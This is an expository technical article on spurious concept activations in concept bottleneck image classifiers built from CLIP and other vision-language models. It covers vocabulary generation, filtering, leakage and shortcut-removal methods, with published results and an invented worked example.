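# Spurious concept activations in concept bottleneck models built from vision-language models

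## How a concept bottleneck is built from a vision-language model, and how a concept can be spurious

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is an image classifier that first scores an image on a list of named concepts, such as "red beak" or "overcast sky", and then computes a label from those scores alone. A person can therefore read the scores to see why the model chose a label, and can change one to see whether the label changes too. Both uses depend on each score measuring the concept it is named after. In many recent CBMs, a language model writes the list of concepts, and a vision-language model (VLM), which has learned from images and text together, supplies the scores. Nobody has checked image by image that these scores match the concepts.

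A concept score is a spurious activation when the concept is either absent from the image or present but irrelevant to the label. In both cases, the score can change the prediction.

### Human concept labels and their cost

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its present name. Models that predict attributes first and a label second go back at least to 2009, but end-to-end neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh and colleagues gave a deep network the same shape by resizing one of its layers to have one unit per concept and adding a loss that pulls each unit towards its concept. The model is then

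$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)),$$

where $g$ maps the image $x$ to a vector of concept scores and $f$ maps that vector to the label. Training needs concept labels as well as class labels, and people supplied them. For 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species there were 112 yes-or-no attributes (wing colour, beak shape and so on). For 36,369 knee x-rays there were 10 variables that radiologists had assessed, bone spurs among them.

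Koh and colleagues trained $f$ and $g$ in three ways. In the independent scheme, $f$ learns from the true concept labels. In the sequential scheme, $g$ is trained first and $f$ learns from its outputs. In the joint scheme, a single weighted loss trains both at once. The choice of scheme matters for leakage because in the sequential and joint schemes $f$ learns from raw scores, including any information they contain beyond the concepts. On birds, the joint model got 19.9% of labels wrong and the sequential model 24.3%, against 17.5% for a standard network. On the x-rays, both bottleneck models did slightly better than the standard network.

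The concept scores were wrong on only about 3% of the bird attributes, but that figure measures agreement with the species' usual appearance, which can differ from what the photograph shows. Because the individual annotations were noisy, Koh and colleagues replaced them with the majority label for the species. If more than half of the crows were labeled as having black wings, every crow counted as black-winged, presumably including a crow whose wings are out of view. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied post hoc interpretability methods to CBMs with pre-specified expert concepts and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything semantically meaningful in the input. CBMs can therefore have this problem without VLMs, but VLMs made it possible to build a CBM without any concept labels that someone might use to notice it.

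Researchers did without the labels because collecting them takes too much work. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) pointed out in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that real training sets rarely come with concept annotations. Their method needs some labelled examples per concept but not a fully labelled training set, and on the bird data they found that an original CBM needed 20 times as many annotations to reach similar performance. Labelling by hand is impractical for large datasets. The first CBM for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million training photographs, used 4,505 concepts, and labelling every photograph on every concept would take over four billion judgements.

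### The pipeline, from phrases to a label

Building a concept bottleneck starts with the concept vocabulary, the list of phrases that the bottleneck scores. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. In *Language in a Bottle*, which introduced the model LaBo, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) collected 500 descriptive sentences per class from GPT-3 and split them into shorter phrases. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took their vocabulary from ConceptNet, an open knowledge graph with entries such as "a cat has whiskers". Filters then remove some phrases, such as those that nearly repeat the class name. Asking for things seen "around" a class adds its surroundings to the vocabulary by design, and Oikarinen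 and colleagues left that request out for their bird model.

The next step is to score each phrase against each image, usually with CLIP, a VLM that consists of an image encoder $E_I$ and a text encoder $E_T$ with a shared output space. The CLIP score of image $x$ and phrase $t$ is the cosine similarity of their embeddings:

$$s(x,t) = \frac{E_I(x)\cdot E_T(t)}{\lVert E_I(x)\rVert\,\lVert E_T(t)\rVert}.$$

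The formula returns a number for any image and any string, but no particular value indicates that the concept is absent from the image or that the string doesn't describe anything that could be photographed.

LaBo uses these scores directly as the bottleneck. Post-hoc CBM does nearly the same. It represents each concept as a vector $c_j$ and projects the image's features $h(x)$ onto it, $\langle h(x), c_j\rangle / \lVert c_j\rVert^2$. The vector comes either from a linear classifier that separates labelled images with the concept from images without it or, where no labelled images exist, from CLIP's embedding of the phrase. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reached 83.3% accuracy with 206 concept vectors from text and 77.7% with 170 from labelled images. Because the number of concepts also differed, it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the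 source of the vectors, and higher classification accuracy does not show that the concepts are better. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also warned that CLIP is less reliable on specialised concepts such as the "blue whitish veils" that dermatologists look for in skin lesions.

Label-free CBM, the model of Oikarinen and colleagues, instead trains a separate concept layer, so that its backbone (the pretrained image encoder that feeds the layer) need not be CLIP at all. For each concept $j$, take the layer's outputs over all training images, $q_j$, and CLIP's scores over the same images, $P_j$. Training standardises both to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, raises every entry to the third power and maximises the cosine similarity of the results:

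$$\mathrm{sim}_j = \frac{\bar{q}_j^{\,3}\cdot \bar{P}_j^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar{q}_j^{\,3}\rVert\,\lVert \bar{P}_j^{\,3}\rVert}.$$

Cubing the scores makes the images with extreme scores dominate. An image three standard deviations above the mean enters with the value 27, and an image one standard deviation above it with the value 1. This helps when the highest CLIP scores are right, but training pushes the layer hardest to copy them even when they are wrong. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that the reliability of a concept layer trained this way depends on CLIP's, and that CLIP's scores for a given photograph may not match what the photograph contains.

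*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) replaced the similarity score with the output of Grounding DINO, an object detector that draws boxes around whatever a phrase describes. A phrase counts as present if the detector is confident enough in at least one of its boxes. The concept layer learns to predict these yes-or-no surrogate labels, which replace the human labels that Koh and colleagues used. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) compares the designs by the supervision that the VLM provides, and the table below uses the same division.

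| Model | Where the concept signal comes from | What the model does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | Labelled example images, or CLIP's embedding of the phrase | Projects image features onto the concept's vector |
| Label-free CBM | CLIP scores on the training images | Trains a concept layer on any backbone to match their pattern |
| LaBo | CLIP scores, at prediction time as well as in training | Uses the scores as they are |
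| VLG-CBM | Surrogate labels from Grounding DINO's boxes | Trains a concept layer to predict yes or no |

The final layer turns concept scores into a label. It is linear in all four models and sparse in most of them, because a penalty on the size of the weights drives most of them to zero. Oikarinen and colleagues tuned the penalty to leave 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. LaBo instead passes its weights through a softmax, which makes every weight positive, so a high score can never count directly against a class. All of these final layers learn from class labels. If grey skies happen to go with bus stations in the training photographs, a weight on "overcast sky" lowers the loss, and nothing in the training procedure prevents it.

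A concept bottleneck can reduce accuracy only slightly. Label-free CBM, with 4,505 concepts, classified 71.95% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 76.13% for the standard network it was built from. Yang and colleagues found that, on average over 11 datasets, LaBo was more accurate than a classifier trained directly on CLIP's image features when there was one training image per class (63.35% against 51.69%) and slightly less accurate with all the data (85.72% against 87.38%).

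### Activation, weight and contribution

The numbers in an explanation are usually not raw scores. Oikarinen and colleagues standardise each concept over the training set before the final layer, and Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, do likewise with CLIP scores. Writing $r_j(x)$ for the raw score of concept $j$, whether from CLIP or from a concept layer, the concept activation is

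$$a_j(x) = \frac{r_j(x) - \mu_j}{\sigma_j},$$

with $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ the mean and standard deviation of that score on the training images. An activation of 1.8 therefore means "1.8 standard deviations above the average training image". It is not a probability. Zero means an average score, which for a rare concept may be close to absence and for a common one may not be.

Each class $k$ has a weight $w_{kj}$ for each concept and a constant $b_k$, and the model picks the class with the highest total:

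$$z_k(x) = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\,a_j(x).$$

The product $w_{kj}\,a_j(x)$ is the contribution of concept $j$ to class $k$. The explanation shows these contributions, typically as a bar chart of the largest. A contribution can be positive because the weight and the activation are both negative. Oikarinen and colleagues display such cases as "NOT" followed by the concept. In one of their examples, the lack of "a rosy breast" counts in favour of a red-headed woodpecker.

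Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues stress in *Text2Concept* that a linear final layer makes it possible to compute every concept's contribution exactly. This is an advantage over methods that approximate a network's behaviour after the fact, but only the step from activations to label is exact, and the activations themselves can be wrong. On a dataset with 28 annotated attributes, their model classified 93.8% of images correctly, almost as many as a linear classifier that received the true attributes (94.5%). Yet its attribute scores had an average AUROC of 0.8, so for a typical attribute, an image without it outscored an image with it about one time in five.

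### An invented example

In this invented example, a CBM classifies a photograph of a street on a clear day as either "bus station" or "car park". The model has four concepts, and the constants $b_k$ are zero.

| Concept | Activation | Weight, bus station | Contribution | Weight, car park | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bus | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| passenger shelter | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | -0.2 | -0.06 |
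| parked cars | 0.9 | -0.5 | -0.45 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| overcast sky | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.26 | -0.1 | -0.18 |
| **Total** | | | **1.23** | | **0.68** |

The model predicts "bus station". The "overcast sky" concept makes by far the largest contribution, although the sky in the photograph is clear. Setting that activation to zero changes the totals to -0.03 for "bus station" and 0.86 for "car park", so the prediction becomes "car park". The activation adds 1.26 to "bus station" and subtracts 0.18 from "car park", which shifts the gap between them by 1.44, while the final gap is only 0.55. With the other three activations fixed, any "overcast sky" activation above about 1.11 produces the same error.

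Anyone who compares the bar chart with the photograph will notice this. A reader who has only the chart may find it odd that the model recognised a bus station partly by its weather, but can't know that the photograph shows different weather.

### What can be wrong with an activation

The sky concept in the example has two separate faults, which the literature often conflates with two others. The four faults need different tests because each concerns something different: an activation on one image, a concept's relation to a label, the wording of a phrase, or a concept's behaviour over a whole dataset.

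**The concept is not in the image.** *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "concept hallucination" for cases where a model infers a concept from contextual cues and not from its presence. The definition also covers concepts wrongly scored as absent, but only the narrower sense, a high activation for something that is not there, matters for the sky example. In a real case from Oikarinen and colleagues, their ImageNet model labelled a photograph of a strainer "poke bonnet", a type of hat, with the concept "a hat" active at 2.70. When they set that activation to zero, the model predicted "strainer". Such errors may not be accidental, since CLIP scores depend on what a scene suggests as well as what it contains. *CHOQOLATE* (2026), a later work on CLIP-based bottlenecks, still describes a known weakness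 in which absent but semantically suggested concepts score about as high as present ones.

**The concept is visible but irrelevant.** Suppose the sky over the same street really is grey. The activation of 1.8 is now correct, but the model still bases its label on the weather. Oikarinen and colleagues similarly distinguish errors caused by incorrect activations from errors caused by final-layer weights when every activation is correct. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) gives an explicit rule for deciding which concepts are irrelevant, written as an instruction for a language model that stands in for human reviewers. Under this rule, a concept is spurious if it is not a physical or anatomical attribute of the object itself and may correlate with the label through dataset bias without being causally related to what the object is.

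That works well for birds, or for cats and dogs. It works less well for scenes such as bus stations, which have no anatomy. In the Label-free model for scene recognition, snow and ice rightly support the class "Mountain Snowy". Tapli and colleagues say contextual cues are often critical for high-level understanding, and they list VLG-CBM's inability to capture them with its boxes as a limitation. Koh and colleagues were more permissive still: a CBM may use swelling to predict arthritis even if swelling does not cause it, provided that the two go together. The disagreement is partly about where the model will be used. A correlate is harmless as long as it holds, but snow no longer goes with a bus station photographed in July. To judge whether a concept is relevant, one has to decide what the label means, because the image alone cannot settle it.

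**Some concepts cannot be shown in an image.** Srivastava and colleagues found "loud music" and "location" among the concepts of Label-free CBM. Debole and colleagues found more in published bird vocabularies, including "Song is a trill" in LaBo's and "Loud, rasping voice" in Label-free CBM's. They also list phrases that make no sense for a bird, such as "A Mohs hardness of 10". CLIP scores any string, so "loud music" gets an activation, and standardising gives it the same spread as "red beak", however little its raw scores varied. The activation may help the classifier if the phrase scores high on pictures of concerts, but nothing in the picture can make it right or wrong. Srivastava and colleagues expected their detector to filter out such phrases, reasoning that it could not draw a box around a sound, but Debole and colleagues found "A loud caw" in the filtered vocabulary of VLG-CBM.

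**The activation leaks the label.** Leakage is label information in a concept's activation that has nothing to do with the concept's name. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines it through mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With $C_j$ the true state of concept $j$, $\hat{C}_j$ the model's representation of it and $Y$ the label, the concept leaks the label when

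$$I(\hat{C}_j; Y) > I(C_j; Y).$$

This means the model's concept score predicts the label better than the concept's true value would. The same work distinguishes this from inter-concept leakage, in which the representation of one concept contains more information about another concept than the true concept labels do.

A concept score can carry more information than the true answer to whether the concept is present. Handwritten digits, the setting that *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) uses, give a simple example. Suppose the task is to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a three" and "is a four". Both concepts are false for an eight and for a nine, so the true answers cannot distinguish the two digits. But the scores are soft values that vary with the digit's shape, and a nine may look slightly more like a four than an eight does.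 A classifier trained on these scores can pick up the difference. More generally, a concept layer projects the image's features onto a few directions, and some of the image's structure survives the projection whatever the directions are called. Tapli and colleagues used random strings of letters as concepts, and their linear CBMs still reached more than 85% accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

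Some researchers defend leakage, as the title of the 2026 work suggests. When the named concepts are not enough to determine the label, a model restricted to them can lose a good deal of accuracy, and it needs extra information to avoid that loss. But this argument only concerns performance, and it does little for a reader who takes "overcast sky: 1.26" to describe the sky.

Debole and colleagues add a condition that distinguishes leakage from hallucination. Wrong concept scores count as leakage only when they systematically improve label prediction across the whole dataset, rather than on a single image, beyond what the true concepts allow. The street photograph alone therefore cannot show whether "overcast sky" leaks. Showing that would require many photographs of bus stations and car parks, with the true state of the sky recorded for each, and evidence that the activation predicts the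 label better than the true state of the sky does.

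## Choosing and pruning the concept vocabulary

Some spurious activations originate in the concept vocabulary, before CLIP scores any images. A model can use "overcast sky" to recognise a bus station only if that phrase is on the list. Language models write most of these lists without access to the images, and the usual filters remove phrases that are long, repetitive or meaningless. These filters are much less effective at removing phrases that describe something visible and distinctive but irrelevant to the label.

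### What a language model writes about a class

GPT-3 learned from text, and text about a bird describes where it breeds as well as what it looks like. In *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*, Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024) gave GPT-3 the three prompts from Label-free CBM, including the one asking for things seen around a class, and a fourth asking for features that distinguish one class from another. Their task had two classes, can openers and letter openers. The 47 phrases they collected included "a sharp blade" and "a lever for opening cans", but also "a fridge", "a cupboard", "a mailbox" and "a printer". The last four are sensible answers to the prompt about surroundings, but they don't describe an opener.

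Asking a language model to describe appearance doesn't prevent it from supplying facts that no photograph can show. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-3 prompts such as "describe what the axolotl looks like", but one of the three phrases with the largest weights for the arctic tern is "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia". For the Barberton daisy, one is "named after the city of barberton", and for dermatofibroma, a benign skin lesion, one is "generally not painful". De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found "warm to the touch" in a language model's vocabulary for skin images. They also found "medical report", which a camera could capture but which appears nowhere in the dataset.

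A phrase that suits one class can also end up explaining another. *V2C-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists the top concepts of several models side by side. In CDM, a bottleneck that also uses GPT-3's phrases, the top three for "ice bear" were "white wingtips", "referees" and "a note from Santa". The top three for "hot pot" included "droopy lips and ears". GPT-3 presumably wrote these phrases for other classes, and the final layer gave them weight wherever their scores happened to help.

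Yang and colleagues had crowd workers rate the five LaBo phrases with the largest weights for each of 20 classes in each dataset. The workers marked 4.8% of the phrases as non-visual, 8.0% as nonsensical and 10.2% as containing words they didn't know. None of these categories covers phrases that describe something visible but irrelevant, so the ratings don't measure how common phrases about habitat and weather are.

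### Filters on wording and on CLIP scores

Oikarinen and colleagues clean their vocabulary with five filters. Four run before the concept layer is trained, and the fifth, the projection filter, runs afterward. They measure the similarity between phrases by averaging the estimates of two text encoders, one from CLIP and one trained on sentences. Together, the five filters cut an ImageNet vocabulary from 9,087 phrases to 4,380. The last column of the table gives the vocabulary's size with a single filter turned off.

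| Filter | Removes a phrase if | Phrases left without this filter |
|---|---|---|
| Length | it has more than 30 characters | 5,347 |
| Similarity to classes | its similarity to a class name exceeds 0.85 | 4,671 |
| Similarity to other phrases | its similarity to a phrase already on the list exceeds 0.9 | 6,515 |
| CLIP activation | its five highest CLIP scores on the training images average below a cutoff chosen for the dataset | 4,478 |
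| Projection | the trained concept layer matches its CLIP scores with a similarity below 0.45 on validation images | 4,462 |

The text-only filters remove most of the discarded phrases. The two filters that use images each remove about 2% of the phrases that reach them, and neither establishes that the concept appears in the images. A phrase passes the CLIP filter if it scores high on five images out of more than a million. It passes the projection filter if the concept layer reproduces CLIP's scores well, including any wrong ones. No filter tests whether a phrase is relevant to the label.

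Accuracy can't be used as a warning sign either. It stayed between 71.88% and 71.93% whichever filter was off, except for a drop to 70.90% without the near-duplicate filter, where training failed to make the final layer sparse enough. Oikarinen and colleagues expected accuracy to change little, since they designed the filters to improve readability and reduce computation.

LaBo starts with many more candidates and selects from them. After removing class names from the phrases, Yang and colleagues choose a subset $C_y$ of the candidates $S_y$ for each class $y$, usually 50 phrases, that maximises

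$$\mathcal{F}(C_y) = \alpha \sum_{c \in C_y} D(c) + \beta \sum_{s \in S_y} \max_{c \in C_y} \cos(s, c).$$

The term with $\cos(s, c)$, the cosine similarity between the text embeddings of phrases $s$ and $c$, rewards coverage: every candidate should have something similar in the chosen set. The term with $D$ rewards phrases that discriminate between classes. To compute it, take the average CLIP score of phrase $c$ on the training images of each class, and divide by the sum over classes to get shares $p(y' \mid c)$. Then

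$$D(c) = \sum_{y'} p(y' \mid c) \log p(y' \mid c),$$

which is lowest when the phrase scores equally on all classes and reaches its maximum, zero, when a single class has the whole share. The function $\mathcal{F}$ is submodular, meaning that a phrase adds less the more the set already contains. A greedy search, which adds the best remaining phrase at each step, therefore comes within a constant factor of the best possible set.

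With one training image per class, this selection raised average accuracy over 11 datasets from 59.24% with randomly chosen phrases to 63.03%. With all the training data, the gain was only 0.65 points. Choosing the phrases with the highest CLIP scores for the class did worse than choosing at random in both settings.

However, a shortcut also discriminates between classes. If the photographs of one seabird all show open ocean, an ocean phrase gets a high $D$. The crowd workers' ratings suggest a further problem, which is that LaBo's selection made phrases more useful to the classifier but made their scores agree less, on average, with what people saw. For each phrase, the workers chose which of CLIP's ten top-ranked images it described. Averaged over the datasets, they chose 22.5% of the images for randomly selected phrases and only 14.1% for LaBo's. Yang and colleagues explain that the selection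 favours specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP to match to images. Blurry CIFAR pictures account for part of the low percentages, and on ImageNet alone the selection improved the ratings.

### Shared and class-specific vocabularies

Label-free CBM pools its phrases across classes, so a model of this kind can apply "a note from Santa" to a bear. LaBo selects phrases for each class separately, so near-identical phrases can appear many times. In *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose a middle course that gives each phrase a list of the classes it belongs to. On CIFAR-10, "hooves" belongs to deer and horses, "two wings" to birds and aeroplanes, and "horizontal stabilizers" to aeroplanes alone.

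One method asks GPT-4o for concept phrases by giving it a class's name and a few varied photographs of the class, so the phrases don't come from text alone. It keeps a phrase if its four highest CLIP scores on images of the class average above 0.20. It then merges any two phrases whose scores follow nearly identical patterns across all the images, and the surviving phrase inherits the classes of both. A cap $K$ limits how many phrases a class may have to itself. Accuracy rose sharply as $K$ increased from zero to one but levelled off after two.

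The resulting models need few concepts. Zhao and colleagues' partially shared model has an average accuracy of 78.4% across 11 datasets, using an average of 545 concepts per dataset. DN-CBM, which learns concepts from CLIP's features and names each one after the closest word, reached 76.3% with 8,192 concepts, and LaBo reached 75.1% with 7,900. (These averages are calculated from the paper's accuracies for each dataset. Its own summary gives 77.3% for DN-CBM and 72.8% for LaBo.) The shorter vocabulary also looks more sensible in the paper's examples. For a photograph of a bird, DN-CBM's top concepts include "Debian" and "Turkmenistan", while the partially shared model's include beaks, wings and plumage.

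The accuracy doesn't show that the concepts are better, because the class lists also enter the training labels. An image counts as having a concept only if its class is on the concept's list and its CLIP score exceeds 0.20. The concept layer therefore learns partly to recognise classes. Zhao and colleagues also propose a combined measure, concept-efficient accuracy:

$$\mathrm{CEA} = \frac{\mathrm{ACC}}{(\log_k m)^{\beta}}, \qquad k = \lceil \log_2 l \rceil,$$

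where $m$ is the number of concepts, $l$ the number of classes and $\beta = 0.25$. The base $k$ is the smallest number of yes-or-no concepts that could tell $l$ classes apart. The measure penalises long vocabularies but takes no account of meaning, so replacing "hooves" with "referees" would change it only if accuracy changed.

Their tests of the CLIP threshold show that such a filter has a narrow useful range. Lowering the threshold from 0.20 to 0.10 brought back only three concepts on average, so the filter was removing almost nothing at the chosen setting of 0.20. Raising it to 0.30 reduced the vocabulary to 145 concepts and accuracy to 57.6%.

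### Vocabularies from images and from the backbone

A vocabulary can also come from images. He et al. start with common English words, combine adjectives with nouns, and match the resulting phrases to unlabelled photographs that resemble each class. The five best-matching phrases for each photograph get one vote each, and the 500 phrases with the most votes remain as candidates for the class. When trained on all the training data, the resulting models were about as accurate as LaBo (85.6% against 85.2% on average).

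Drawing the vocabulary from the pictures removes concepts about breeding grounds and etymology, but not concepts about surroundings. The top concepts for "ice bear" became "white bear", "white enclosure" and "white animal". If many of the photographs come from zoos, the enclosure is a real feature of them, so the vocabulary will include it.

He and colleagues also removed every word that could describe food from the vocabulary of a food classifier. With one training image per class, accuracy fell from 58.6% to 29.7%, but with all the training images it fell only from 92.8% to 86.3%. Accuracy is therefore a better test of a vocabulary when there are very few training images, because with enough of them even random strings can support an accurate classifier.

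Two 2026 methods derive the vocabulary from the backbone's features. Both train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each image's features as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. A model that takes images as input then names each direction based on the photographs that activate it most.

Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, add a step to filter out shortcuts. They instruct a language model to rate each candidate concept from 1 to 10, giving high scores only to concepts that are visually identifiable, discriminative and free of shortcuts such as background. In their bird example, "white bellies" gets 8 and "aquatic environment" gets 3. They discard the low-scoring concepts, then select a subset of the rest whose text embeddings best reconstruct the image features. Average accuracy over 11 datasets was 86.97%, close to the 87.38%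 of a classifier on the image features themselves. Thirty-nine volunteers rated the explanations on whether the concepts were visible, described the image and had a causal link to the label, and the full method scored better than a version without the rating step. However, the step depends on the language model's idea of what belongs to the class, and the model rates a concept by its name, which may not match what activates its direction.

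De Santis and colleagues treat the name of a direction as a hypothesis. GPT-4.1 proposes the name after seeing ten images that activate the direction and ten that don't. It then labels whether the concept is present in up to 1,000 images, and the researchers train a new concept layer on those labels. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts in their ImageNet model. When that model was restricted so that about five concepts accounted for 95% of each class's total contributions, it reached 72.2% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for Label-free CBM and 76.2% for the original network.

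The concepts were also easier to learn. On birds, the average AUROC for predicting them was 0.90, compared with 0.62 for a version of VLG-CBM that used phrases from a language model. However, each model was tested on its own concepts and its own machine-made labels, so these scores measure consistency, not whether the labels are correct. If a backbone has learned to recognise waterbirds by the water, it will have a direction for water, and the method will name it. This helps an auditor see what the network relies on, but it also adds the shortcut to the vocabulary. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no systematic way to check whether a model has learned a concept as intended or through a spurious correlation.

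### An entropy measure for the whole vocabulary

The filters so far judge phrases one at a time or in pairs. Tapli and colleagues instead give a whole vocabulary a score for a given dataset before anyone trains a CBM. They assume that a good explanation is sparse, so that on any image a few relevant phrases should stand out from the rest. Starting from standardised activations $a_j(x)$, they convert the activations on each image into shares that add up to one and compute the entropy of those shares:

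$$p_j(x) = \frac{\exp(a_j(x))}{\sum_{k}\exp(a_k(x))}, \qquad H(x) = -\sum_{j} p_j(x)\ln p_j(x).$$

The vocabulary's score is the average of $H(x)$ over all images, and lower is better. Because entropy grows with the number of phrases, the calculation uses only the 100 phrases with the highest activations on each image. The maximum is then $\ln 100 = 4.605$, which occurs when all 100 are equally active. A second version averages the activations over all images of a class, computes the entropy of the top 100, and averages the results over classes.

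They compared a relevant vocabulary with terms from Wikipedia's page on Roman law and with random strings of letters. GPT-3 generated the relevant phrases for ImageNet100 (a 100-class version of ImageNet) and the scene dataset Places365, while those for birds came from human-made attributes. The main results use SAIL, a VLM whose scores spread more widely than CLIP's. The table also includes Tapli and colleagues' results with CLIP.

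| Vocabulary | ImageNet100, SAIL | ImageNet100, CLIP | Places365, SAIL | Places365, CLIP | Birds, SAIL | Birds, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant phrases | 3.660 | 4.479 | 3.077 | 4.482 | 4.305 | 4.456 |
| Roman law terms | 4.504 | 4.480 | 4.505 | 4.472 | 4.491 | 4.422 |
| Random strings | 4.565 | 4.555 | 4.566 | 4.557 | 4.553 | 4.542 |

The exponential of an entropy gives the number of equally active phrases that would have the same entropy. With SAIL on ImageNet100, this number is 39 out of 100 for the relevant phrases, 90 for the Roman law terms and 96 for the random strings. On Places365, the numbers are 22, 90 and 96. The ranking also held on ImageNet100 with the top 10 or the top 250 phrases.

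With CLIP, the measure hardly separates relevant phrases from Roman law terms. The two differ by 0.001 on ImageNet100, and the Roman law terms score better on birds and scenes. Tapli and colleagues warn that no single threshold works for every VLM, but they also describe the separation as clear across all models, which their CLIP figures don't support. Most of the bottlenecks described here use CLIP, so their builders would have to run this check with a different VLM from the one that supplies the concept scores.

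Even with SAIL, the entropy score tests for meaningless vocabularies, not for irrelevant phrases. If 99 phrases have an activation of 0 on a photograph and "overcast sky" has an activation of 3, the entropy is 4.27, down from 4.605 when all 100 activations are 0. The drop would be the same if the active phrase were "bus", or if "overcast sky" had the same activation on a photograph of a clear sky. A weather phrase that has a high activation on some images therefore improves the score.

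Averaging over classes is meant to deal with concepts that are present but irrelevant, and it helps when grey skies are spread evenly over the classes. But if they occur mostly with bus stations, the phrase "grey skies" stands out in the average for that class and lowers the entropy, and this is also when a classifier would learn to use it.

The measure has been tested only weakly as a pruning tool. Tapli and colleagues mixed bird attributes with random strings in a ratio of three to one, then repeatedly removed the phrase whose absence lowered the entropy most. They report that random strings made up 17.9% of the removed phrases, compared with 13.7% when phrases were removed at random. Random removal from this mixture should give about 25%, so the figures are more likely the percentage of all the random strings that each procedure removed. Under either reading, the measure's advantage is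 about four percentage points, and a spell-checker would also have caught these strings.

### Removing phrases that match a dataset's shortcuts

To find irrelevant phrases, a filter needs information about how the dataset's labels correlate with its backgrounds. Kim and colleagues obtain this automatically, using LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, to describe every training image in a sentence and GPT-3 to extract keywords from the descriptions. They compute the correlation between each keyword's presence and the class label, and flag keywords above a threshold of 0.2 or 0.3. They then delete every vocabulary phrase whose text embedding is close to that of a flagged keyword.

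The method was tested on three datasets with known shortcuts. In a dataset of cats and dogs, the training photographs show cats on sofas or beds and dogs with benches or bikes, while the test photographs show both with a shelf. The method flagged all four objects from the training photographs, along with "computer", "leash" and "frisbee". In the opener dataset, where can openers usually appear next to a can, it flagged "can". The third dataset, Waterbirds, has birds pasted onto new backgrounds, with most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land. Here "tree" correlated with landbirds at 0.58 and "water" with waterbirds at 0.46.

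Detection worked better than removal. The filter removed "leash", "a cat bed" and "a cat toy" from the cat and dog vocabulary but left "a litter box", "a scratching post" and "a food bowl". It removed "a can" from the opener vocabulary but left "a kitchen", "a desk" and "a mailbox". For Waterbirds, it removed 16 of 444 phrases, including "a beach or ocean scene" but also "a green body color", which describes the bird and should have stayed. The word "green" correlated with landbirds, probably because of the foliage behind them, and the filter compares words without distinguishing what they describe.

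A more basic difficulty is that good concepts correlate with the label, as spurious ones do. The phrases most strongly suspected of being spurious for cats and dogs were "kitty" (0.96) and "puppy" (0.97). Correlation can flag a phrase, but someone still has to decide whether it belongs to the class.

Kim and colleagues then trained CBMs on the filtered vocabularies, using LLaVA's yes-or-no answers as surrogate labels. They report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst, such as photos of can openers without a can.

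| Model | Cats and dogs | Openers | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 62.1% | 68.0% | 72.6% |
| Label-free CBM | 64.1% | 82.5% | 55.0% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 71.4% | 45.0% | 31.6% |
| Filtered vocabulary, LLaVA labels | 78.0% | 90.0% | 83.2% |

Most of the improvement probably comes from the labels, not the filter. On cats and dogs, setting the threshold high enough to keep every phrase lowered worst-group accuracy from 78.0% to 75.2%, so the filter added about three points. On Waterbirds, LLaVA's labels reached 80.8% with the same 112 bird attributes that gave post-hoc CBM 31.6%. The figure for openers also depends on a correction step that hides the background before LLaVA answers questions about two of the concepts. Without that step, the result was 80.0%, below Label-free CBM. Post-hoc CBM had only three concepts for openers ("sharp", "knife" and "opener"), so its failure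 there is weak evidence against the method.

Still, leaving a phrase unpruned can lead to errors. In Label-free CBM, "a can" had one of the two largest weights for can openers, and the model tended to misclassify can openers photographed without a can.

### When context is evidence

Removing every phrase about surroundings would make a scene classifier much worse. In the Places365 model of Tapli and colleagues, the strongest concepts for "ocean" include "seaweed", "a surfboard" and "a boat ramp", and those for "palace" include "guards". A surfboard is reasonable evidence that a photograph shows the seaside, even though it isn't part of the sea. Their CIFAR-100 model, which recognises objects, relies on "the sky" and "weather" for clouds, which few would call a shortcut. Its reliance on "a kitchen", "a compost bin" and "a greenhouse" for sweet peppers is harder to defend.

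"A kitchen" would be excellent evidence for the scene "kitchen", so the problem is pairing the phrase with the wrong class. A filter that deletes the phrase from a shared vocabulary removes the good pairing along with the bad one. The class lists of Zhao and colleagues could be used to record which pairings are legitimate, but their method fills in the lists from GPT-4o's answers and similarities between scores, without checking relevance. To use the lists against shortcuts, a builder would have to review them by hand or delete unwanted concepts after training, when the builder can see from the weights which ones matter.

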